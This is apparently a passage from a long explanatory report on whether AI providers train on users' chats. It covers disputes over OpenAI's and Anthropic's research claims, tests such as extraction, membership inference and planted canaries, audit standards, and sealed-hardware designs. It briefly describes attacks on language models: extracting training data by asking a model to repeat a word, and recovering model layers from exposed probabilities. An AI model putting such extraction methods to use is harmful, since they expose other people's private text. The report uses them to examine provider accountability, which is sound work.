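The similar method is weak evidence that OpenAI trained on the drafts, because the method was already public. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa originally developed it, according to Scientific American, and OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet. The rumour may also have helped. Willison compares it to computer security, where hearing that a program has an unfixed flaw can be enough for people to send their agents looking for it. Kevin Bryan, an economist at the University of Toronto, wrote that OpenAI had partly followed rumours of a promising strategy, and he called it unfair to suggest that the company had trained on the pair's input.

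The differences between the proofs are also weak evidence, this time in OpenAI's favour. Altman could compare OpenAI's proof only with what the pair had published. When Alpöge began reading OpenAI's proof, he thought it looked more like another of the pair's Euler proofs, which was unpublished. He said this early on and in passing, so it doesn't prove much, but it means that comparing the published papers can't settle the question.

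OpenAI began training the model on 28 August, 13 days after the pair's breakthrough. Buckmaster took this as an admission that it had used data from after the breakthrough, but a company can start training in August on data it collected in spring. The dates don't rule out training on most of the pair's drafts, though, because those were written before the breakthrough.

The type of account the pair used also matters, because OpenAI's rules differ for business and personal accounts. Buckmaster wrote that he paid for the tools from his research funds, but did not mention the type of account or whether he had turned training off. If he used a personal account with training on, OpenAI's terms allowed it to train on the drafts.

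#### What OpenAI could have checked

De-identification probably explains why OpenAI could not simply say that the chats were not used in training. Once it has separated a chat from the account, it can't look up which training data came from Buckmaster. But the text of the chat is still there, so with the pair's permission, OpenAI could have searched its training data for unusual sentences from their drafts. This would find copies but miss summaries and any exercises built from the drafts. OpenAI did not mention such a search in its announcement.

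Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, confirmed on X that the company uses feedback and de-identified data to improve ChatGPT and Codex "in a holistic way", and said every such company does the same. His statement describes the general practice, which nobody disputed, but doesn't show what happened to one person's drafts.

Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem*, wrote on 13 September that the admission about de-identified data came from OpenAI's "initial account", which may mean that the company had since changed that account. On 6 October, OpenAI published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which included more results from the same model, ten summaries of its reasoning, estimates of the computing power it used and the number of problems it had tried. In *A Modest Proposal*, Peter Woit of Columbia University had urged mathematicians to demand details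 of the agents, prompts, dates and training data. OpenAI's announcement supplied some of these details but did not mention user data.

### Thom and the flat denial

On 1 August OpenAI announced that its Astra model had solved ten open mathematical problems. One solution produced the first known non-sofic group. Groups are the structures mathematicians use to study symmetry. A group is sofic if every finite part of it can be imitated, as closely as one likes, by shuffling a finite set of objects. Nobody had known whether all groups were sofic.

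Andreas Thom of TU Dresden and Gábor Kun had published work on this problem, and OpenAI acknowledged that its result relied heavily on that work, according to InternetUA's *Математик Андреас Том просить OpenAI довести, що вона не використала його роботу* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a report in The Verge. Thom and a colleague had also spent months discussing unpublished extensions of the work with ChatGPT. He emailed two OpenAI researchers, Bubeck and Mark Sellke, to ask whether those chats had been in the training data or accessible to the model while it worked on the proof. Sellke replied: "Regarding your conversations with ChatGPT: that did not happen."

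After OpenAI's more cautious statement about Buckmaster, Thom published the exchange. He argued that Sellke's answer could only be about access, and Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026) reported that he called it "plainly dishonest". Thom did not claim to have proof, but he found it suspicious that Astra had used his approach, because most researchers preferred one based on quantum games. However, his papers with Kun were public, and a model that tries thousands of approaches could use one that most experts don't prefer.

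Thom had turned training off on 29 June, about a month before OpenAI's announcement. The opt-out covered only new conversations, a limit that IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Hired Contractors To Review ChatGPT Chats* (2026) put in its headline a week after his posts. If training had been on until 29 June, OpenAI was free to train on several months of his chats. Proof that it had done so would show that Sellke's answer was wrong, but not that OpenAI had broken a promise about training.

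Sellke may have had good grounds for his answer. For instance, a flat denial would be justified if OpenAI had finished collecting Astra's training data before Thom's chats, and giving that date would probably have ended the argument. Without a fact like that, it is hard to see how OpenAI could be certain about Thom's chats and uncertain about Buckmaster's. The CyberSec Guru's *Did OpenAI's Group Theory Breakthrough Come From a Mathematician's Private ChatGPT Conversations?*, a blog post that reprints much of the exchange, lists what would settle the dispute, including the settings on Thom's account, the datasets behind each version of the model and a definition of "de-identified data". Notebookcheck found no public reply from OpenAI as of 10 September.

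Thom's most useful point is that de-identifying his chat by removing his name would leave his mathematical idea in it. Removing the directors' names from the flour contract would likewise leave the pricing formula.

### Anthropic and the CRISPR-like enzymes

Anthropic announced in September 2026 that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude (*Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, October 2026). He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

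The New York Times had already reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (September 2026) that, according to Anthropic, Claude was not trained on user transcripts and the company's biology team could not access them. This covers both questions Thom had asked OpenAI, so it is a more complete answer than his.

But the part about training is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's consumer terms. Since autumn 2025, those terms have allowed it to train on chats from personal accounts whose owners leave the training setting on. If "not trained on user transcripts" applies to every Claude model, Anthropic asked millions of people for their chats and then used none of them for a year. That is possible, since its models take up to two years to develop. Anthropic may instead have meant only the model that found the enzymes, or only the Copenhagen team's chats, which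 its terms would normally exclude from training if the team had a commercial account. Anthropic could have made its meaning clear by naming the model and the period.

### Getting the text back out

If a company's answer isn't enough, users can test the model. The most convincing test is extraction, which means getting the model to reproduce the text. The owner of the flour business could give a new model the opening of the pricing clause and ask it to continue. If it produced the whole formula, including the odd rounding rule and the three decimal places, guesswork would be a very poor explanation.

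Extraction is stronger evidence of training when the text is private than when it is published. The *New York Times* has argued in its lawsuit that ChatGPT's near-copies of its articles show that OpenAI trained on them. CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic, notes that near-copies alone don't prove direct, unauthorised use. Other websites quote and republish news articles, so a model could have learned the words from those sites. The flour contract exists only in the owner's files, the customer's files and the chat. The owner would still need to ask from a different account, because the chatbot might otherwise look up the contract in its memory of earlier chats.

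Extraction rarely works on text that a model saw only once, and providers try to prevent models from revealing their training data. Willison once asked someone at OpenAI whether a password that Codex read by accident could later appear in a stranger's chat. The person assured him that the company worked hard to prevent this, but wouldn't describe how. A filter that blocked such output would protect users, but it would also hide evidence that OpenAI had trained on the password. OpenAI has also restricted one way of testing for training data. After researchers extracted some by asking ChatGPT to repeat a word forever, 404 Media reported that such requests now violated OpenAI's terms of service.

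Extraction would have been little help to the mathematicians because they were worried about ideas, and a model can learn that a certain construction works and then write it up in entirely different words. Buckmaster and Alpöge also couldn't have tested the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof, because OpenAI had not released it.

### Membership inference

Membership inference is a statistical test for subtler evidence that a given text was in a model's training data. It works because training lowers the model's loss on the text it trains on. The loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigns to the text. If the loss on the flour contract is unusually low, the contract may have been in the training data.

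*Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025) tested whether OpenAI had trained on 34 books from O'Reilly Media, some of whose text is behind a paywall. O'Reilly owns the company, so he had an interest in the result. Their multiple-choice test needs no access to the model's probabilities. The researchers gave the model an exact passage from a book and three paraphrases, and asked it to pick the original. If a book was not in the model's training data, the model should do about as well on it as on books published after that data ends.

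GPT-4o scored 82% on the paywalled text, meaning that if one book that could have been in the training data and one that could not were picked at random, the first would get the higher score 82% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo was relatively better at recognising the books' public samples, and the much smaller GPT-4o Mini recognised neither the public nor the paywalled text.

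This is decent evidence about the books as a group but poor evidence about any one of them, because the test would put about one pair in five in the wrong order. It also can't show how the text got into the training data. Dataconomy reported that the researchers acknowledged users might have pasted excerpts into ChatGPT. If that is how it got there, the study is evidence of training on chats.

#### The missing control

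Suppose the owner finds that a model's average penalty is 1.1 per token on the flour contract and 1.6 on ten other contracts that nobody has pasted into a chatbot. This difference would not be good evidence that OpenAI trained on the chat if the owner's contract borrowed half its clauses from a trade association's template on the web, because the contract would then be easy to predict even without that training.

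To rule this out, the owner would need to know how the model would have scored the contract if OpenAI had trained it on the same data without the contract. Nobody outside the company can make that model, and even OpenAI would have to repeat a very expensive training run. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das, Kamath and Tramèr, 2024) argues that an accusation needs a known false alarm rate, which can't be soundly calculated without such a model.

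Rosenblat and colleagues used newer books as a substitute. Newer books can differ from older ones in ways unrelated to training, such as mentioning newer software. The researchers checked for this problem by using several models with the same cutoff date. If newer language alone explained the result, GPT-4o Mini should have shown the same pattern, and it did not. This is some evidence against that explanation, but a small model may also be too weak to detect differences that a large one can.

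Researchers can build the missing models at a smaller scale, as Hayes and colleagues did in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), with models of up to a billion parameters. Even with these controls, the score generally stayed below 70% in realistic conditions. The closest thing to a fair test is therefore not very sensitive, at least for text that a model sees once during pretraining.

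### Planting a canary

A user can avoid the problem of the missing control by planting a canary in the text beforehand. A canary is a unique string whose later appearance in a model shows that the data was used. Carlini and colleagues describe how to rank canaries in *The Secret Sharer* (2019), and Zhang and colleagues accept a randomly chosen canary as one of the few sound kinds of evidence.

To test an account with training turned on, the owner of the flour business would have a computer generate 1,000 random codes in the same form, such as "mill reference QV7-KD2-9XT", and pick one at random. The owner would paste that code into several chats and never send the other 999 to anyone. When OpenAI released a newer model, the owner would measure the probability the model assigned to each of the 1,000 codes and rank them from most to least probable.

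If OpenAI didn't train on the chats, the planted code is equally likely to land in any of the 1,000 places, because the computer could just as easily have picked any of the other codes. The probability that it comes first by chance is therefore 1 in 1,000, and the probability that it comes in the top five is 5 in 1,000. This is true even though some codes will be easier for the model than others, because the easy codes were no more likely to be picked. The owner doesn't need to know anything about how OpenAI built the model.

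The owner should give the list of codes to someone else before planting anything, so that nobody can claim the owner chose the winning code afterwards. The account used for the ranking must have no memory of the original chats. Measuring the unsent codes sends them to OpenAI, so the owner should generate a new set of 999 for each later test.

Repeating the test makes a false alarm more likely. An owner who tried 20 unrelated models would have about a 2% chance of a false first place (1 − 0.999²⁰). If 1,000 people each tried it once on a model that had seen none of their chats, on average one would get a first place by luck, and that person would be the most likely to post about it.

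Buckmaster and Alpöge had something like accidental canaries. Alpöge mentioned that they had given parts of an unpublished Euler proof joke names, such as "smooth criminale". If one of those names had appeared in the 2.7 million messages that OpenAI's agents exchanged while solving the Navier–Stokes problem, it would have been hard to explain as coincidence. Anyone with the messages could search for the names in minutes. The test would be less reliable than one using a random code, because other people can think of the same pun. Finding none of the names also would not show that the model had learned nothing from the drafts.

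### When the canary doesn't come first

In September 2026 an anonymous programmer wrote online that they had planted hundreds of canaries in chats with all the big providers and got very few hits. They concluded that the companies weren't yet training on chats effectively. It is hard to tell whether a few hits are more than chance without knowing how many codes that were never sent would also have produced hits. Even no hits at all would be weak evidence that the companies hadn't trained on the chats.

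Providers train on only some of the chats they are allowed to use, and may hold them for years before using them. A random code also looks like a password, and OpenAI's Privacy Filter masks passwords. If the provider uses the chat only as a question for a stronger model to answer, or only to learn from a rating, it may never train a model to predict the code.

A model may not memorise a user's text even when the provider trains on that exact text. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024), Meeus and colleagues planted made-up sentences in books and trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on them. Existing tests could not detect medium-length sentences that appeared 100 times. Longer ones that appeared many more times were detectable, with a score of 75%. Larger models memorise more, so detection is probably easier with today's chatbots, but few users would paste the same paragraph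 into 1,000 chats.

Suppose the owner sees a 50% chance that the provider trains on chats like these. Suppose also that a provider that does would pick the planted chats one time in 100, and that a model trained on them would rank the code first one time in five. The code would then come first about 0.3% of the time if the provider trains on chats (0.2% through training and 0.1% by luck) and 0.1% of the time if it doesn't. If the code doesn't come first, the owner's estimate that the provider trains on chats should fall from 50% to 49.95%.

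With the same figures, a first place would raise the owner's estimate to only about 75%, not 99.9%, because the test so rarely catches a provider that does train on chats. Using more unsent codes easily fixes this. With 99,999 of them, the sent code would come first by luck only once in 100,000 tries, and a first place would raise the estimate to about 99.5%, assuming that a memorised code still came first.

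To check whether a provider respects an opt-out, a user could plant different codes in two accounts, one with training on and one with it off. If only the code from the first account consistently ranked first among the candidate codes, over many pairs of accounts, that would be fairly good evidence that the provider was honouring the setting. If neither code ranked first, the test would be too weak to show anything. One user could hardly plant enough codes, but a consumer association with several thousand volunteers could.

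### Why the probabilities matter

All of this assumes that the owner can measure the probability the model assigns to each code, but chatbots show only the text they write. Some programming interfaces also give the probabilities of the few most likely next tokens, but the next token of a random code will almost never be among them unless the model has memorised the code very well.

Suppose the code is ten tokens long. A model that was not trained on it might give each token a probability of 0.001, for a total penalty of about 69. A model that has partly memorized it might give each token 0.3, for a total of about 12. Anyone who could see these totals could easily tell the two models apart. Without them, the owner would have to keep asking the model for the code until it appeared. The probability of getting all ten tokens right is 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million, so this would take about 170,000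 attempts on average. A multiple-choice question like the one Rosenblat and colleagues used would be quicker, but it discards most of the information.

Providers have reasons to hide these numbers. Competitors can use them to train a cheaper copy of a model, and attackers can use them to extract other people's text. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues used access to such numbers to recover one layer of several commercial models, after which OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces. The risks are real, but the restrictions also make it harder for users to discover that a company has broken its promise.

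A provider could allow the test without revealing its probabilities by accepting a list of 1,000 codes and returning only their order. Competitors and attackers would learn much less from the order than from the probabilities. But a dishonest provider could find the user's code in their chats and move it down the list, so someone other than the provider would have to run the ranking.

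## What can an independent audit establish?

Someone with access to a provider's training records can answer questions that users can't settle by testing a finished model. But "we did not train on this chat" is still hard to prove, because it is a negative claim about everything the company did. Finding the chat in a training set disproves the claim, but an auditor who doesn't find it still has to consider whether the company trained on a copy without the names, a summary, a rewritten answer, or a dataset that another team put together last month. The systems also keep changing during the audit.

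### From the switch to the model

The practical approach is for an auditor to start from the user's setting and follow the data forward. If the owner of the flour business opted out on 10 March, five kinds of record would help the auditor do this.

| Record | What an auditor could confirm | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| History of the account's settings | Training was off from 18:40 on 10 March | Other systems may never have read the setting |
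| The filter that selects chats, and its log | The filter checked the setting and rejected the owner's chats | A separate route, such as the one for safety research, may bypass the filter |
| Manifest, a list of what a dataset contains | No listed chat came from the account after that date | De-identified copies carry no account number |
| Access logs | Which staff and programs opened the stored chats | A log seldom gives the reason |
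| Links from datasets to models | Which datasets each training run read | A model may have learned from another model that trained on the chat |

Records that trace data in this way are called data lineage. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes lineage from provenance, which also covers who created the data and what rights came with it. An opt-out is part of provenance, so a company could trace the contract perfectly into a dataset and still have no record that its owner had opted out.

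*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that developers record each dataset's sources, filters and versions, the configuration of each training run, and any waivers for particular data. The waivers deserve an auditor's attention because an exception for one project is a likely way for opted-out chats to enter the training data.

Meta's *Scaling Privacy Infrastructure for GenAI Product Innovation* (2025) describes a working system of this kind. Meta traces what people say to its AI glasses from its web servers into logs, then into data warehouse tables, and then into training jobs and the models they produce. A job on protected data starts only if Meta permits that use for every dataset involved. Meta (2024) explains that it previously controlled access to individual datasets, which meant auditing a great many of them, and then moved to controls that act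 as data is processed.

Meta's account of its own controls is decent evidence that a very large provider can keep records that trace data through its systems, so complexity is a weak excuse for not keeping them. But the controls enforce Meta's own rules, and they could work perfectly while still allowing training on the chats of people who object, because Meta gives most users no clear way to opt out.

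### What the certificates cover

Providers often show business customers the results of outside assessments, which customers could easily mistake for proof that opt-outs work. Under SOC 2, an American standard, an accountancy firm examines a company's controls and writes a report, which the company shares with customers. The process doesn't produce a certificate, as arc42's *SOC 2* explains. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on a single date, while a Type II report also covers how well they worked over several months.

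According to Bright Defense's *SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026), security is the only category a SOC 2 audit must cover, and companies design their own controls. If a provider includes privacy and adopts a control that keeps opted-out users' chats out of training, the auditor should test that control. Otherwise, the auditor may never check whether those chats are used for training.

ISO 27001, ISO 27701 and ISO 42001 are international standards for how a company manages information security, privacy and AI, respectively. A certificate means that an outside body has checked the company's policies, responsibilities and internal reviews. ISO 27701 is the most relevant here because companies that follow it are expected to give people a way to withdraw consent or object. However, an auditor could find the opt-out button without checking whether the company keeps the data of people who press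 it out of training.

An audit's scope matters as much as the standard it applies. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) tell auditors to confirm that earlier SOC 2 and ISO assessments covered the training environment and data pipelines, and to check whether the company can trace sensitive data from its source to a deployed model. They also mention tracking consent for datasets. An auditor who followed this guidance closely would learn much about how the company handles training data.

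AIUC-1, a newer standard for AI agents, directly covers how a company uses customers' data for training. But the control, as reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Establish input data policy*, requires a policy, and the typical evidence is the terms of service, the privacy policy or a data processing agreement. An auditor can therefore pass a company for putting its promise in writing. The control is stricter about deletion, where the evidence might be a screenshot of the software that deletes expired data.

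None of these standards requires an auditor to opt out, send a chat and look for it in the training data. No large chatbot provider appears to have published the result of such a test.

### The clean report on Facebook

A 2012 FTC order required Facebook to have an outside firm assess its privacy practices every two years. PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) did the assessment covering February 2015 to February 2017. According to EPIC (2018), an American privacy group that obtained a redacted copy, PwC concluded that "Facebook's privacy controls were operating with sufficient effectiveness". By then Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had harvested the data of 87 million users. Facebook knew that Cambridge Analytica had improperly obtained user data, but it is unclear whether Facebook told PwC.

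The assessment method made such a miss more likely. MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations* reports that companies chose the standard they were assessed against and could change it between assessments, as Facebook did. The assessor needed only a "reasonable basis" for its conclusions, so written policies often counted as evidence. A reviewer could have found all of Facebook's written procedures in order without learning that the developer of a quiz app had passed user data to Cambridge Analytica.

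In June 2019, while the FTC was investigating Facebook, PwC submitted an unfinished assessment with the opposite conclusion. PwC would have found that the controls were not effective enough if it had completed the work, according to The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy*. That October, the FTC's chairman wrote that the agency had "effectively removed" assessors, "in this case and others", by declining to re-approve those whose work had been "insufficiently rigorous" (Communications Daily's *FTC Removed Facebook’s Pre-Cambridge Analytica Privacy Auditor* (2019)). The FTC could therefore veto an assessor, but it did so only after the harm had occurred. A better assessment would have used criteria that Facebook didn't choose, required the company to disclose known incidents, and examined where the data had gone.

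### "No-logs" audits

Providers of virtual private networks (VPNs), which route customers' internet traffic through the provider's servers, also have to prove a negative. Many promise to keep no logs of what customers do online, and some hire auditors to check.

*DuckDuckGo VPN No-Log Policy Audit* (Szymczak and Rzepecki, 2026) describes 12 person-days of work for the Polish security firm Securitum. The auditors read the source code of DuckDuckGo's own VPN software, chose live servers at random, and compared servers in different regions. DuckDuckGo's staff managed their access to those servers. The auditors confirmed all nine claims they examined, including that no engineer could turn on logging alone. They also found that a broad group of people could potentially change the company's code, and recommended tighter checks. Their conclusion applies to the service "as configured at the time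 of the audit".

A single audit goes out of date quickly, so NordVPN (2026) has had its no-logs claim checked six times, most recently by Deloitte Lithuania. According to Tom's Guide's *NordVPN completes sixth no-logs audit*, Deloitte's work in late 2025 lasted about five weeks, compared with about one week in 2023. Most of the year still goes unexamined, but a company that routinely logged traffic would have to hide it during every audit.

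A no-logs promise is easier to audit than an opt-out. A VPN company that makes this promise shouldn't have any logs of its customers' activity, so an auditor who finds one has found a breach. OpenAI can legitimately store chats from people who have opted out of training, so an auditor has to establish that those chats never enter a training dataset. VPN audits are a good model for checking zero data retention, but not for checking opt-outs.

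### A sample audit

An auditor could open test accounts over several months, 300 with training turned off and 300 with it on, using ordinary devices and not telling the provider which accounts they were. The auditor would send an invented contract from each account containing a distinctive but ordinary-looking sentence, such as a rule that Thursday's flour must arrive in blue sacks. A random code would be easier to find, but a privacy filter might mask it.

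Some weeks later, the auditor would search for all 600 sentences in the pool of chats that the provider had cleared for training. The 300 from accounts with training on should be there. If they aren't, either the search isn't working or the provider hasn't processed those chats yet, and the auditor can't conclude anything from the absence of the other 300. Searching inside the company avoids the weaknesses of testing a finished model with canaries. *Behavioral Canaries* (2026) points out that canaries are poorly suited to detecting what a model learned through reinforcement learning.

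Suppose the filter wrongly lets through 1% of accounts that have opted out. Each test account then has a 99% chance of showing no failure, and all 300 show none with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. If the auditor finds no failures, that gives roughly 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. This is a loose limit for a service the size of ChatGPT. If 5% of its 900 million users had opted out, a 1% failure rate would affect 450,000 of those 45 million people.

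| Test accounts with no failures | Failure rate ruled out with 95% confidence | People affected at that rate, out of 45 million |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% or more | 450,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% or more | 45,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% or more | 4,500 |

These figures hold only if the test accounts behave like real ones. If a fault turns training back on when a subscription lapses, a test of new accounts with no subscription will miss it, however many accounts it includes. The auditor should put a separate group of accounts through each event that might change the setting, such as a lapsed subscription, a switch to a new phone or a product launch.

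An auditor who searches only a training set can also miss a broken filter, because the set may contain only a small share of the cleared chats. Suppose the provider picks one cleared chat in 100 at random. If the filter had stopped working altogether, only about three of the 300 refused chats would reach the set, and there would be a 5% chance that none did. If the filter failed for one account in ten, the auditor would miss the failure about 74% of the time.

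If the provider keeps a sealed record of which account each cleared chat came from, a computer can check every chat, rather than a sample, against the setting in force when the user sent it. The auditor can then use the planted chats to test whether those records are accurate. To find summaries and exercises made from a refused chat, the auditor needs lineage records that link the derived text to its source.

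### Cost, secrecy and who pays

The DuckDuckGo audit took 12 person-days, and a first audit of a chatbot provider would surely take far longer. Much of the work would go into building the records, which the provider needs anyway to keep its promise. Repeating the comparison afterwards should take fairly little work.

Trade secrets are a reasonable concern because the mixture of data in a model is commercially valuable. Accountants already handle a similar problem by examining confidential figures and publishing only an opinion. An auditor could publish the period covered, the number of test accounts, the failures and the systems the audit left out, without describing the training data. Such a report would be more useful to consumers than the audits some business contracts allow, whose results stay confidential.

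The audit could itself expose users if the auditor reads their real conversations. Using invented contracts avoids this problem. To hide which accounts the chats belong to, the provider could run the comparison on its own machines with scrambled account numbers.

Conflicts of interest over payment are harder to fix. Zeltser notes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that a company seeking that certificate chooses its auditor and which of its products the audit covers. The startup behind the standard writes the rules, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance to certified companies. He compares this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when the companies being rated paid the agencies. The startup's founders reply that they would lose money on insurance claims if they certified bad products. That is a fair answer for accidents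 that lead to claims, but people whose chats end up in a training set will probably never find out, so they won't file claims.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, discusses alternatives to having the audited company pay. For instance, a regulator could choose the auditor and bill the company. The Facebook case suggests that it isn't enough for a regulator to approve the company's choice of auditor.

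The same proposal calls for continuous assurance, because audit results go out of date. AIUC-1 already includes quarterly technical retests. For opt-outs, a provider could rerun the full comparison every month and bring the auditor back once a year, or sooner if it rewrote the filter.

### Cryptographic proof of training data

An auditor who reads a manifest must still trust that the company trained on the data it lists. Cryptographers are working on ways for companies to prove this. A provider would first publish a hash of its dataset, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. It would then produce a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that someone did a calculation correctly without revealing the inputs. In ZkAudit, which *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes in a survey, the provider proves that the committed data produced the committed model. Auditors can later request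 the result of any calculation on that data, such as the number of records that came from accounts on the opt-out list.

These proofs are slow to produce. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, cite a system that takes just under a second per training step for a model with 10 million parameters, and the models behind the main chatbots are thousands of times larger. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) therefore presents fine-tuning as the natural starting point, when developers freeze the large model and train only a small add-on. This could suit chats, which probably enter late in training, though providers may well adjust the whole model. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) links such a proof to a policy on which data may be used, which could include an opt-out. But according to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), the proofs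 don't hide the training procedure, which is often a trade secret.

Liu and Sharma propose a method that needs less computation. At every training step, their software records a hash of the data and a compressed fingerprint of the model before and after, in a signed chain that is hard to edit without leaving traces. It then reruns a random sample of steps to check whether the recorded data produces the recorded change. In tests on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, the system reran 1% of steps and caught nearly all data tampering large enough to corrupt a model. Training the largest model took at most 19% longer.

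One person's chat is far smaller than that. If the provider falsified a single step to hide the flour contract, rerunning 1% of steps would miss it 99% of the time. If it falsified 300 steps, the rerun would miss all of them only about 5% of the time. A provider that trained on the contract by accident would have no reason to falsify anything, so the contract would be in the signed record and a search would find it. The method is weakest against a provider that deliberately hides one chat, which is also the least likely case.

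Confirming that a trainer left something out requires access to both the training data and the model, so the method can't certify anything to the public about a model available only through an app. An auditor inside the company could have that access. The software that signs the record runs on the trainer's machines, and Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't tamper with it.

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) warns that a small change to a text produces a very different hash, even when the meaning stays the same. If OpenAI masked the directors' names, the hash of the whole contract would no longer match. Liu and Sharma's record can be searched for fragments, so a search should still find the untouched pricing clause, but it would not find a reworded summary of it.

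## Can a service be built so that the provider cannot misuse prompts?

An audit examines what a provider did with prompts it could read. Stopping the provider from reading them would be a stronger protection. Ordinary encryption can't do this for a chatbot, because it protects a message only until it reaches the recipient, which here is the provider's own model. Axios' *OpenAI weighs encryption for temporary chats* (2025) described this as a basic obstacle for ChatGPT. Some mathematical techniques can calculate directly on encrypted text, but Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* calls them expensive and esoteric.

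Apple, Meta and Google use trusted execution environments, hardware-isolated parts of a computer whose contents the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read. This separates the company that runs the chip from the company that secures it. Meta, for example, owns its servers, while AMD and Nvidia design the protection.

### How a sealed prompt is processed

Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper last updated in October 2026, describes the process in detail. Suppose the owner of the flour business pastes the contract into Incognito Chat, a private mode of Meta's chatbot in WhatsApp.

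The phone first obtains an anonymous credential, which proves the phone belongs to a genuine WhatsApp user without revealing which one. It then contacts Meta through a relay run by another company, Fastly. The relay sees the phone's internet address but not the request, and Meta can pass on the encrypted request without seeing the address.

Meta's systems choose a server, and the phone sends it a new random number. The server's security processor replies with a signed report called a remote attestation. The report contains a fingerprint identifying the software the server is running, a digest that covers the phone's random number, and a digest of an encryption key created inside the sealed area.

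The phone checks that the signature traces back to AMD, whose root key is built into the app. It checks that the random number is the one it sent, so nobody can reuse an old report. It also checks that the software's fingerprint appears in a log kept by Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, and that Meta has not withdrawn that version. If any check fails, the phone doesn't send the contract.

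If they all pass, the phone encrypts the contract with a temporary key that only the phone and the sealed area hold, so Meta's other computers carry scrambled data. Inside the sealed area, the software decrypts the contract, the model writes its answer, and the software encrypts the answer for the phone. The software writes nothing to storage and discards its working data when the request ends, so the phone has to send the earlier conversation again if the owner asks a follow-up question.

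The hardware alone doesn't prevent training, since a sealed machine could still run a program that trains a model on users' prompts. Attestation makes the provider's promise checkable by tying it to one particular program, which outsiders can examine for code that saves chats or trains on them.

### Whom the owner still has to trust

The owner has to trust AMD and Nvidia, whose keys are used to authenticate the hardware. Meta's design does not try to prevent attacks that need their collusion. The owner also has to trust Cloudflare to keep its log honestly and Fastly not to combine its information with Meta's.

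*The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (Christakis and Swire, 2026) lists most of these dependencies but doesn't discuss the WhatsApp app, which Meta also writes. The app handles the contract before encrypting it and performs all the checks, so Meta could release a version that skips the checks or sends a copy of the contract elsewhere. Ordinary encrypted messaging has the same weakness. Sealed hardware on the server would not prevent such a change, though it would be risky for Meta because researchers can reverse-engineer the app.

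Some text also leaves the sealed area by design. Christakis and Swire write that Meta "does not receive plaintext at any point", but Meta's white paper describes an exception for web searches. When the model needs current information, it writes a search query and sends it unencrypted to Meta's systems, which forward it to a search company. Meta allows up to five queries per prompt, each up to 100 characters long, and does not attach the user's identity. A 52-character query such as "Flour price formula linked to weight of unsold bread" would still give away the owner's idea. The app shows the user each query afterwards, and the user can turn web search off beforehand.

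### Apple, Meta and Google

Apple introduced *Private Cloud Compute*, the best-known system of this kind, in 2024 to handle Apple Intelligence requests too demanding for an iPhone. It ran on Apple's own chips. Apple promised to publish every version of the software it put into service and to record each version's fingerprint in a public log that nobody can alter unnoticed. An iPhone sends data only to a server that can prove it is running software recorded in that log.

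In June 2026 Apple extended the system to Google's data centres, using Nvidia and Intel chips, to run larger models that it had developed with Google's Gemini technology. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that the company keeps a tamper-evident ledger of all the Google hardware involved. For the most sensitive components, it requires proof from at least two independent makers, so one compromised maker isn't enough to make a phone accept false proof. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, describe Google's side of the project.

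The extension may benefit privacy because Google holds the machines while Apple approves the software, so neither company controls both. But Apple was still phasing in the protections over the summer. It still runs its own servers alongside Google's, according to InfoQ (2026), which expected an updated security guide later in the year.

Meta first used Private Processing for WhatsApp features such as message summaries. On 13 May 2026 it announced Incognito Chat for WhatsApp and its separate Meta AI app, to roll out over the following months. Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* (2026) says no one, "not even Meta", can read these conversations, which disappear by default. Christakis and Swire call it the first real deployment of the kind of protection Christakis had proposed as Sealed Mode. Christakis has an interest in saying so because the proposal was his, but the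 comparison is fair. The protection doesn't cover Meta's ordinary chatbot.

Google announced Private AI Compute in November 2025. It runs on Google's own AI chips and handles tasks such as summarising recordings on Pixel phones. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a December 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, estimated a chance of about 70% that both OpenAI and Anthropic would launch something similar by mid-2027.

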